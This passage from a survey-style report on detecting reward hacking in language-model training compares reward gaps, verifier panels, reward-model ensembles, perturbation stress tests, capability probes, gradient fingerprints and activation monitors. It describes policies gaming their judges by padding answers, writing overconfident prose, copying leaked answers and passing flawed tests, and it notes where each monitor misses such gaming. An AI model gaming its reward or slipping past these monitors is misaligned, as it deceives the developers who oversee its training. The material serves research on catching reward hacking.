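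The reply rests on a weaker assumption than full detection does, namely that the alarm fires more often on gamed checkpoints than on honest ones. If the rates were equal, the examiners would do no better than chance. Only earlier runs with measured true quality can show whether the rates differ, and the rates may differ for some exploits but not others.

The Wordle study makes a similar proposal for policies that have moved too far for the logs to evaluate. A developer would first test those that often choose actions the old policy would almost never take. In the experiment, this rule would have ranked all three hackers ahead of the benign improver. The policy that farmed for four turns would also have ranked high, at 12%. It didn't count as hacking under the study's test because graded truth stayed level, but a developer would want to know about it because its proxy score had risen without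 any real improvement.

The author says the rule could fail against a reward-hacking model whose exploit uses only actions that were already plausible under the old policy. Gradual gaming of a graded reward probably often works this way. The starting model might well have written a slightly longer answer or a slightly more confident sentence, and these become a problem only when nearly every output has them.

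An alarm is also most useful while a run is still going. After the run, if gaming persisted once it started, examiners could find its onset among 100 checkpoints with about seven inspections, by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. This search can fail if gaming comes and goes, as it did in the Wordle run where the model dragged out its games around the 80th group but had stopped by the 100th. During training, there are no later checkpoints to compare, and the developer has to decide whether to inspect now. An alarm can prompt an inspection earlier than planned, but a steady drift may never set it off, so some inspections have to follow a fixed schedule.

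## The case for comparing the proxy with a second evaluator

Proponents of a second evaluator argue that no single measure can reveal gaming, because gaming is by definition a disagreement between the proxy reward and the true reward. A second score for the same rollouts would distinguish the two runs with identical proxy scores, because careful examiners would give the essays at step 300 a mean of 8 in run A and 3.5 in run B.

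### Calibrating the reward gap

The reward gap $g(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is positive when the proxy overrates the policy's outputs and negative when it underrates them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that the size of the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset. Suppose the true quality of a policy's essays rises from 5 to 6 marks out of ten, and three judges mark them.

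| Judge | Mean mark at start | Mean mark later | Gap at start | Gap later | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two marks to every essay | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Marks accurately, but out of 20 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Increasingly overrates confident prose | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge who adds two marks has a large gap throughout, even though a constant offset does no harm. The paper suggests reporting $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, to separate errors present from the start from those that training has amplified. This subtraction removes a constant offset but not a difference in units. The judge who marks out of 20 shows the same change as the judge who overrates confident prose, although the policy is gaming only the judge who overrates confident prose.

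Units can differ even if both evaluators mark out of ten, because one may use more of the scale than the other. To correct for this, the developer can have both evaluators score a few hundred responses from the starting policy and convert their scores to a common scale. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) does this by subtracting an offset from each evaluator's scores and dividing by a scale factor, using responses set aside for the purpose. The conversion must then stay fixed, because if the developer subtracted each evaluator's current mean at every checkpoint, both means would always be zero and the gap between them could never grow.

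Subtracting the starting gap also hides any exploit that the starting policy already used. The gap can widen because the proxy reward rises while quality stays level, or because quality falls while the proxy reward stays level, so a developer should look at both means as well as the gap.

### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues applied this approach to rubric rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using one of two judges, which they call training verifiers, to assign the reward. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. Because the panel and the training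 verifier graded the same responses with the same rubrics, any gap between their rewards came from the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure.

To follow it over time, they look only at criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy in the verifier's opinion. Let $N = 1$ if the verifier credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $X = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. With rubric weights $w$, the exploitation rate is

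$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,X}{\sum w\,N}.$$

If newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 8 of that weight, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one lenient panel member can keep a criterion out of the count.

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The starting rates matter, as the starting gap does, because an alarm set at 50% would have gone off at the first checkpoint in science, before the policy could have learned much about the verifier's weaknesses.

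A rising rate does not by itself prove that exploitation is growing. Suppose that between any two checkpoints the verifier wrongly credits 60 new criteria through random error, while the number the policy actually learns to satisfy falls from 100 early in training to 30 later on. The rate would rise from 38% to 67%, much as it did in medicine, with no increase in exploitation. But random errors that come and go would not keep raising the proxy reward, and under the weak verifier the proxy reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also point to a real loss of quality. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, whereas the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

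The errors themselves were mostly small exaggerations of completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of them into three types of similar size:

- The verifier accepted part of a compound criterion, such as one warning sign where the rubric required two (36%).
- It gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out (35%).
- It accepted a response on the right topic that did not make the required claim (29%).

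These shares barely changed during training. The policy made the same kinds of errors more often, so a developer watching for a new kind of behaviour would have found none.

### Flaws that every judge of the rubric shares

A panel that applies the same rubric as the verifier can't detect problems with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had the panel compare responses from the trained and original models, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance, 0.9 for factual correctness and about 1 for overall quality.

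Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could go wrong with it. In the rubrics they analysed, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90% of the weight, and those that penalise faults or require the judge to verify correctness carried 9%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for the second group fell from 52% to 50%. They describe this evidence as correlational and did not test whether adding more penalties to the rubrics would solve the problem.

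The same three models therefore gave opposite verdicts on the same policy depending on whether they had the rubric. What a second evaluator can detect depends on what it shares with the proxy, and in this run a more accurate verifier wouldn't have closed the gap. The judgements without a rubric are not ground truth either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on individual criteria and found its accuracy similar to the agreement between human graders, but this is weaker evidence of how well the panel judges whole answers.

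### The self-internalization gap

Because the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. It compares the answers the policy writes when the rubric is in its prompt with those it writes when the rubric is left out. A policy that has learned what the rubric requires should write much the same answer in both cases.

At each checkpoint they give the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to each response with the rubric ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and without it ($\ell_{\text{plain}}$). The self-internalization gap is

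$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,(\ell_{\text{plain}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}).$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, because responses written with the rubric are more likely when the policy is given the rubric than when it isn't. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means that the policy depends less on the rubric. Apart from the adjustment for length, $-\Delta$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

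Within each of the four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both climb and then level off will usually be highly correlated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the two curves peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifier, both peaked in the middle of training, while the proxy reward kept rising until about the last checkpoint. Under the strong verifier, all the curves peaked near the end, so only the two runs with the weak verifier really tested the method. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but each configuration had only one training seed.

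Any flaw in the rubric also affects the measure. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the policy was learning to satisfy a rubric that required the wrong things, so $\Delta$ kept moving towards zero until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A second evaluation can also come from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. Where training data are plentiful, the models should agree because the data determine the right answer. On unfamiliar outputs, each model has to extrapolate, and they may do so differently. If reward hacking leads the policy to produce unfamiliar outputs, disagreement between the models should rise.

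Trainers mostly use this disagreement to lower the reward rather than to raise an alarm. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several existing rules for doing so from one formula. In the notation used earlier, with optimisation pressure $b$, it replaces the models' scores $r$ for an output with

$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-b r}\big],$$

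where the average is over the models. With little pressure this is close to the mean score, and as pressure increases it approaches the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $b/2$ times their variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 0.9 and the other two score it 0.1. The mean is 0.74, and the formula gives 0.68 at $b = 1$, 0.26 at $b = 10$ and 0.18 at $b = 20$. The variance rule gives 0.69 at $b = 1$ but −0.28 at $b = 20$, which is lower than any model's score, because the scores form two clusters and are far from normally distributed.

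Hahami and colleagues offer theory rather than experiments. They point out that an ensemble of five models estimates the variance for a single response with a typical relative error of 71%, which is a serious problem for a penalty on individual responses. A monitor can average the variance over many responses, and averaging over 300 reduces the error to about 4% if the individual errors are independent.

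#### A two-model example

Averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. Suppose two reward models score an essay with a true quality of 5. If they give it 3 and 7, their errors cancel and the average is right, despite the large disagreement. But if both overrate confident prose and give it 7.0 and 7.2, the average is 2.1 marks too high even though the scores are close.

More generally, let each model's error consist of a shared part $c$ and a separate part $u_i$, all unrelated to one another. If each total error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, then

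$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

where disagreement is the squared distance of each score from their average.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance of the average error ($\sigma^2 = 1$) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

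The more the two models' errors have in common, the less accurate their average score becomes and the less they disagree. A fall in disagreement could mean that the models have become more accurate or that the policy has found outputs that both overrate.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality, and the policy trains on the average of the two models' scores. The difference $u_1 - u_2$ is unrelated to this average, so by the covariance rule from the idealised model of training, training leaves its distribution unchanged. The average score can therefore become increasingly inflated without any change in how much the two models disagree.

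It is better to train on one model and keep the other for monitoring. The first model's mean error then rises by $\sigma^2$ per unit of pressure, and the gap between the two models' mean scores widens by $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The gap therefore shows half of the inflation when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, and a tenth when it is 0.9. The signed difference between the means is the useful signal because it grows during training.

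#### How many independent judges an ensemble contains

Afrin and Shihab extend these formulas to larger ensembles and prove that the ambiguity of a single reward persists with any number of judges, since a shared error and a real difference in quality produce the same scores. They summarise the overlap as an effective number of judges. If $J$ judges have errors with equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

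$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In a test with actual reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56.

This figure could be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured errors relative to another learned judge, and show that any noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Four independent judges would also appear equivalent to 1.5 judges if the reference judge's noise had 1.25 times the variance of their own errors. Using two reference judges can remove the noise, but only if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the ensemble.

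Finding good reference judges may be the harder problem. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that responses one judge favoured tended to score lower with the other. At least one judge was therefore a poor guide to quality on open-ended tasks, where developers most need a second evaluator.

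Ensembles still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among up to 32 candidate answers to the mathematics problems, for which the correct answers were known. Averaging five judges instead of using one increased the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the winning scores overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges led to significantly better choices than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

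### The Evaluator Stress Test

A developer with only one judge can get a second measurement by changing the response and having the judge score it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, reason that a good answer should keep its score if someone turns its bullet points into paragraphs. If the score falls sharply, the judge was probably rewarding the bullet points.

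For each response $y$ with score $s(y)$, their Evaluator Stress Test generates five variants with a different format but the same meaning, for example by removing headings. It also generates five variants that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. Automatic checks discard variants whose meaning has drifted. The test then calculates the average loss of score under each kind of change, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$, and combines them as

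$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It flags the response if $G$ exceeds 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary lost 0.08 when its format changed and 0.15 when its content did, so $G$ was 0.35 and the test did not flag it.

Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but their own example of gaming has a loss of 0.31 from format changes and −0.12 from content changes, which makes $G$ 1.63. If the format loss were 0.10 instead, $G$ would be about −5 and the test would miss a response whose only advantage was its format. The content variants also have to preserve the meaning, so an ideal judge would give them the original score. This makes the ratio unstable, and format and content losses of just 0.02 and 0.01 would give 0.67 and raise an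 alarm. A developer would do better to also require a minimum loss from format changes.

In reinforcement learning, where outputs are episodes of a game or simulation, the test slightly changes features that an agent might exploit, such as the physics parameters. An agent that depends on a bug in the simulator should then lose its high reward.

#### Precision and recall

Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% in reinforcement learning, on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. For language-model alignment, they report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, on 1,200 responses labelled by human raters. Neither pair of figures measures the perturbation test alone, because the paper describes an ensemble of six detectors for reinforcement learning, and for alignment it combines the test with a tracker of the correlation between judge and human scores and a check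 that the model's reasoning is valid. The alignment figures match the paper's results for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, while other tables give a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% for all tasks together.

The perturbation test seems to improve detection. Without it, the combined F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.734 to 0.694. A baseline that relied on disagreement between reward models scored 0.687 on the same responses.

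Precision would be much lower early in a run, when gaming is rarer. About 17% of the labelled responses gamed the judge, and the method wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If only 2% of responses gamed the judge, the same error rates would give a precision of 21%, so about four in five flagged responses would be false alarms. A developer could still use the method by comparing the share of flagged responses with its starting value, as with the reward gap.

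The test also misses exploits that survive a change of format. On its own, it caught only 12% to 18% of responses that relied on confident falsehoods, sycophancy or invented citations. It would probably also miss a gradual increase in confident tone, since removing bullet points doesn't make the prose less confident. It would probably miss padding too, because the format variants stay within 5% of the original length.

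The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these cases, and correlation does not depend on units or offset. But it requires human scores for current responses, and the paper's protocol calls for human labels only during calibration and in occasional audits. Correlation can also fall without gaming. With GPT-4 as the judge, it fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The same fall would occur if the judge's errors stayed the same size and the standard deviation of response quality halved.

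#### What the early warning precedes

Akter and colleagues claim a median early warning of three checkpoints, measured from the detector's first alarm to the point where human raters prefer the model's responses less than half the time. This is a warning of visible decline rather than of the onset of gaming, since a policy could game its judge for a long time before its responses lose most comparisons. The measurement is also coarse because each run had only ten checkpoints. In addition, the correlation tracker's alarms came at checkpoints 3 and 4, although the paper's protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them.

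#### The earlier detectors

The reinforcement-learning results predate the perturbation test. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same precision and recall for the same six detectors but did not mention perturbations. One of the six looked for anomalies in reward statistics, including the mean, variance, skewness and autocorrelation.

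The later version keeps these detectors but moves them to an appendix. Removing the one based on reward statistics lowers the F1 score only from 0.800 to 0.792, partly because it targets direct tampering with the reward, which was rare in the data. The two detectors whose removal lowers the score most, to about 0.76, both compare the proxy reward with the true reward. These results therefore support using a second measure more strongly than they support the perturbation test. They also depend on having the true reward, which is possible in a simulated game but not for an essay.

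### When both evaluators make the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that the second evaluator may be wrong in the same direction as the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost the same mix of errors in their weak and strong verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They conclude that the errors reflect general difficulties in applying rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. If so, frontier judges may make some of the same errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out for their panel.

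Researchers running an experiment can avoid the problem by creating the error themselves. Wang and colleagues, who added fixed bonuses to rubric scores, pair a biased judge with a clean one in their testbed, CHERRL, so they know where the gap comes from. A developer training a real model doesn't know the proxy's biases and has to choose a second evaluator that is unlikely to share them. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining references that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a learned judge, rather than two similar language models. Where no exact check exists, human examiners are the obvious alternative, but they may share the proxy's preferences if its training data came from people like them.

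The objection weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If the calibrated gap stays flat, the policy may be really improving or may be exploiting errors in both evaluators. If the gap widens, at least one evaluator must be wrong about the newer outputs. That could be the second evaluator, for instance if the policy has begun to write proofs too difficult for it to grade. A person can often tell which evaluator is wrong by reading a sample of the responses on which the two disagree most.

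### The cost of each check

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, so grading 300 responses with three judges takes around 23,000 verdicts at every checkpoint. Their judges grade all the criteria for a response in one call, so these verdicts take 900 calls to frontier models every 25 steps, or 16,200 over 450 steps. The self-internalization gap avoids these calls but requires the policy to write 3,000 responses and score each twice. Akter and colleagues say their test takes about 0.8 seconds per response, or 2.1% of training time in total, plus 25 minutes of human checking per run.

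Gradual gaming takes many responses to detect early because the first changes are small. Suppose the gap between the proxy's score and the panel's has a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 300 responses at each checkpoint, the change in the average gap since the start has a standard error of about 0.016, so a developer could reliably detect a change of about 0.03. Detecting a change half that size would take 1,200 responses and 3,600 calls per check. Checking every 100 steps instead of every 25 would bring the total back to 16,200 calls, but gaming that began just after one check could then continue for almost 100 steps before the next.

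## The case for looking inside the model

A second evaluator can only score outputs the policy has already written, so it detects gaming only after the gaming has begun. Proponents of looking inside the model hope to catch the problem earlier, when the policy has learned what the proxy rewards but seldom acts on it. That knowledge might show up in the policy's activations, in its answers to direct questions, or in the small probabilities it assigns to exploits it has rarely used.

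### What PRIME measures

The most detailed evidence comes from the coding models that Beigi and colleagues trained on the fraction of tests passed. They use the initials of their paper's title, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, for a combination of three capabilities:

- Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program really solves the task.
- Proxy recognition is predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it.
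- Exploit reasoning is explaining how a program could pass those tests without solving the task.

Beigi and colleagues measure PRIME at a checkpoint by showing the model a task and a finished program, then asking it one question, called a direct probe, about each capability. The model sees no test results, and two other language models grade its answers from 0 to 5. The probes reveal more than the model's written reasoning does, since about a third of the exploit reasoning they elicited was missing from what the model wrote while solving tasks.

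The programs stay the same at every checkpoint, so a change in the grades must come from the model. For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues use a diagnostic set of programs that score at least 0.8 on the proxy tests but below 0.1 on a complete set of tests. The PRIME score, $\Phi$, is the share of these programs for which all three answers get a grade of at least 4. For example, if this happened for 70 of 200 programs, $\Phi$ would be 0.35.

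### The order of events

In the main experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters developed the capabilities one after another. The hack rate here is the share of the model's own programs that pass the proxy tests but fail the complete ones.

| Event | Step, by direct probe or hack rate | Step, by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment emerges | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition emerges | 47 | 43 |
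| Exploit reasoning emerges | 103 | 96 |
| $\Phi$ crosses 0.35 | 124 | |
| Hack rate reaches 25% and stays there for two checks | 164 | |

The lead of about 40 steps depends on the threshold of 0.35, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. They did not fix this threshold in advance and then test it on new runs, though the order of events is the same for nearby thresholds.

Correctness self-assessment emerged earliest, but it is not specific to gaming, since a model that is honestly learning to program should also get better at judging programs. The grading instructions also reward a clear, well-argued verdict even if it is wrong. At step 40, after this capability had supposedly emerged, the model still argued in its reasoning that 82% of the hacks it was shown were correct solutions. By step 200 that figure was 14%, and the model acknowledged in 74% of cases that the program failed the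 task. Exploit reasoning is much closer to what a developer wants to detect, and it emerged about 60 steps before sustained hacking.

The higher $\Phi$ was, the sooner sustained hacking began: within about 20 steps once $\Phi$ reached 0.55, within about 40 steps at 0.35, and after more than 60 steps at 0.15. Almost anything that rises during training would appear to forecast hacking in this way, so Beigi and colleagues also grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by their current hack rate. Among those with a rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if $\Phi$ was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. Among checkpoints with a low $\Phi$ that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time, the rate 20 steps later was 25%. This is strong evidence that the probe provides information about future hacking that the current hack rate does not.

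It is less clear how much earlier the probe would raise an alarm. The hack rate was 25% at step 164 and about 40% at step 180. If its log-odds rose at the same pace before step 164, the hack rate would have passed 5% at around step 120, close to when $\Phi$ crossed 0.35. This extrapolation is rough, but a developer with a complete set of tests might get a similarly early warning by setting an alarm at a 5% hack rate.

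### Knowing an exploit and using it

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them on different rewards. In the copy trained on the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but $\Phi$ stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on $\Phi$ would have kept sounding although the model had almost stopped hacking. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the alarm would have correctly indicated that the model was still prone to hacking.

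This copy had already learned to hack, so it can't show whether $\Phi$ would also rise in a model trained on complete tests from the start, which would be the more important test for false alarms. Comparisons between models also suggest that $\Phi$ measures a model's ability to hack more than how much it actually hacks. An instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score in one set of runs, 0.82, but hacked less than other instruction-tuned models with lower scores.

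For each capability, Beigi and colleagues average the model's activations on answers that got a high grade and subtract the average for low grades. The difference is a direction, and projecting new activations onto it measures how strongly the capability is present. On held-out examples, these projections ranked a high-graded case above a lower-graded one 85% to 90% of the time. Removing all three directions from the model cut its hack rate by 26 percentage points but lowered its coding accuracy outside the flawed tests only from 61% to 59%, which suggests that the directions contribute to hacking.

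However, the directions come from step 200, after hacking was established. Beigi and colleagues applied them to earlier checkpoints, so the activation dates in the table are available only in hindsight. A developer who wanted a warning during a run would need directions from a previous run and would have to hope that they still applied.

### Gradient fingerprints

PRIME needs a set of known hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, propose a method called GRIFT that requires someone to read only 32 responses. It starts from the usual training loss for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$,

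$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is low when the model finds each word likely given the words before it. The gradient of this loss shows how each parameter would have to change to make the response more likely. The idea is that a response that works through the algebra and one that copies a leaked answer call for different changes, even if their texts look alike.

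A full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT computes gradients only for small sets of added parameters in five layers. It picks the layers where the model's internal representation changes most from one layer to the next. It then compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and rescales the result to length 1 to produce the fingerprint.

An algorithm called K-means then sorts the fingerprints into two groups around two centres. A reader looks at the 16 responses nearest each centre and decides which group consists mainly of hacks. If $d_H$ and $d_N$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the hacking and non-hacking centres, its hacking score is

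$$S = \frac{e^{-d_H}}{e^{-d_H} + e^{-d_N}}.$$

With distances of 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the score is 0.62.

In one test, the prompts for mathematics problems contained the right answer, disguised as a problem number. The model could copy this number and write a plausible derivation around it. To find out which responses did so, Wang, Pham and colleagues replaced the number with a wrong one and counted a response as a hack if the model then got the problem wrong. The table shows F1 scores for GRIFT, which uses gradients, and for two methods that use the model's hidden states (its activations) instead.

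| Training step | GRIFT | Clusters of hidden states | Trained linear classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The classifier's task may have been harder than that of the linear directions in PRIME, which could explain why it did poorly and they succeeded. The directions capture the model's judgment of a program it is shown, whereas the classifier had to tell from hidden states how the model had arrived at its own answer.

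GRIFT's score drops sharply at step 20 because 92% of responses were hacks by then. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so when few honest responses remain, it splits the hacks between two groups instead of isolating the honest ones. Wang, Pham and colleagues reasonably argue that detection matters less at this stage. The same tendency is also a problem in a run with no hacks, because K-means would still return two groups and the developer would depend on the reader to notice that neither was suspicious.

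The reader in the experiments, GPT-5.3, reliably picked out the cleaner group but overestimated how clean it was. In a coding test, it judged almost every response it read from that group to be honest, but only 55% to 59% of the group was honest according to the swapped-answer check.

GRIFT's early results come from a stage when hacking had begun but did not yet dominate. At step 5 of the mathematics run, 80% of responses in the cleaner group and 36% in the other group were honest, so at least a fifth of all responses were already hacks. The method is probably more useful for removing hacks from training data than for giving advance warning. When Wang, Pham and colleagues used it to filter responses for further training, true accuracy in mathematics was 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for a random selection.

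### Estimating the probability of rare exploits

A policy that uses an exploit once in 10,000 answers may be growing more likely to use it. Measuring this probability by ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of answers at every checkpoint. The research organisation EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws answers from a different distribution where exploits are common and then corrects for the difference.

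A second model, the donor, writes the first few words of reasoning, $y_i$, and the model under study continues from there. Let $E_i = 1$ if the result is an exploit and 0 otherwise. If $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model under study would have written this opening itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the donor's probability, then the estimated exploit rate from $m$ attempts is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

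Suppose the donor nearly always begins by planning to cheat. The model under study begins this way once in 10,000 answers, and half of those answers end in an exploit. If the model continues 100 of the donor's openings, about 50 of the answers end in an exploit, each with a weight of about 0.0001. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 100, or 0.00005, which is the correct rate for planned exploits.

Now suppose the model also produces an exploit by accident in one of every 1,000 answers that begin normally. The true total is then about 0.00105, which is 21 times the estimate. The formula is still right on average, because the donor occasionally writes a normal opening, and an accidental exploit after one would get an enormous weight. But if only one in 1,000 of the donor's openings is normal, that combination occurs only once in a million attempts, so almost every experiment of a realistic size will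 give an estimate that is far too low.

EleutherAI found something close to this with GPT-OSS-20b, which it fine-tuned on examples of coding exploits and then tested on other kinds.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The estimate was about 100,000 times too low at step 1, and by step 100 it was an impossible 110%. The share of exploits that came from reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" fell from 62.5% at step 15 to 16.7% at step 44. Early exploits mostly looked accidental, while the donor's openings led the model towards deliberate ones.

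The donor is a copy of the model under study that EleutherAI fine-tuned to give exploits as answers without any reasoning. When allowed to reason, the donor often plans an exploit but still writes much as the original model would. EleutherAI calls this reasoning interpolation. Five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 440,000.

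Although the absolute estimates were poor, their trend predicted which exploits would become common. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would ever use a type of exploit in more than 10% of its answers. With three checkpoints, each of the six types that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than any of the ten cases that did not. The trend can be accurate even when the estimates are far off, because an estimate that is always too low by the same factor still has the right slope on a logarithmic scale. The slope also tracks deliberate exploitation, the kind that later became dominant.

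But the error varied. Between steps 6 and 15, the overall estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. The ranking was probably perfect in large part because the task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models fine-tuned on unrelated data. Only two came from the model that learned to exploit, and if its eight slopes had been ordered at random, those two would have had a 1 in 28 chance of taking the bottom two places.

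#### Initial frequency is not enough

Even an exact estimate of an exploit's probability would not be enough to predict when onset occurs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step where at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached onset later than policies that had hacked less. Onset also changed with the learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts per prompt, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

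Deng and colleagues therefore simulate training instead of extrapolating from the starting rate. Their simulator tracks the probability that each prompt produces a correct answer, a hack or something else. They use a few runs that need less compute to estimate how each batch of outcomes changes these probabilities. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of the larger model. The simulator doesn't require access to activations, but someone must first label the hacks.

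### Monitors that run while the model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for signs of reward hacking while a model is still generating its response. They fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of responses that exploit how a task is graded. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations of both versions into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A linear classifier then uses these features to estimate, at every token, which version is generating the response. The monitor averages these estimates over the response and flags it if the average is at least 0.5.

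They tested the monitor on held-out versions of the models, trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. When only 5% of the training examples showed reward hacking, the monitor's F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. The monitor's average estimate also rose with the share of hacking examples, although the rise levelled off in Qwen. If a model gradually learns to game its reward, a developer tracking this average during training might therefore see it rise gradually.

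Wilhelm and colleagues did not track the signal over a training run, however. Their claim that signals appear early refers to early in a response, and even this varied by model. The signal was strongest near the beginning of Llama's reasoning and near the end of Qwen's. The classifier also learned to distinguish two fine-tuned versions rather than honest and gamed responses, so it may partly detect stylistic differences between the two sets of training data.

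### When the output already reveals the exploit

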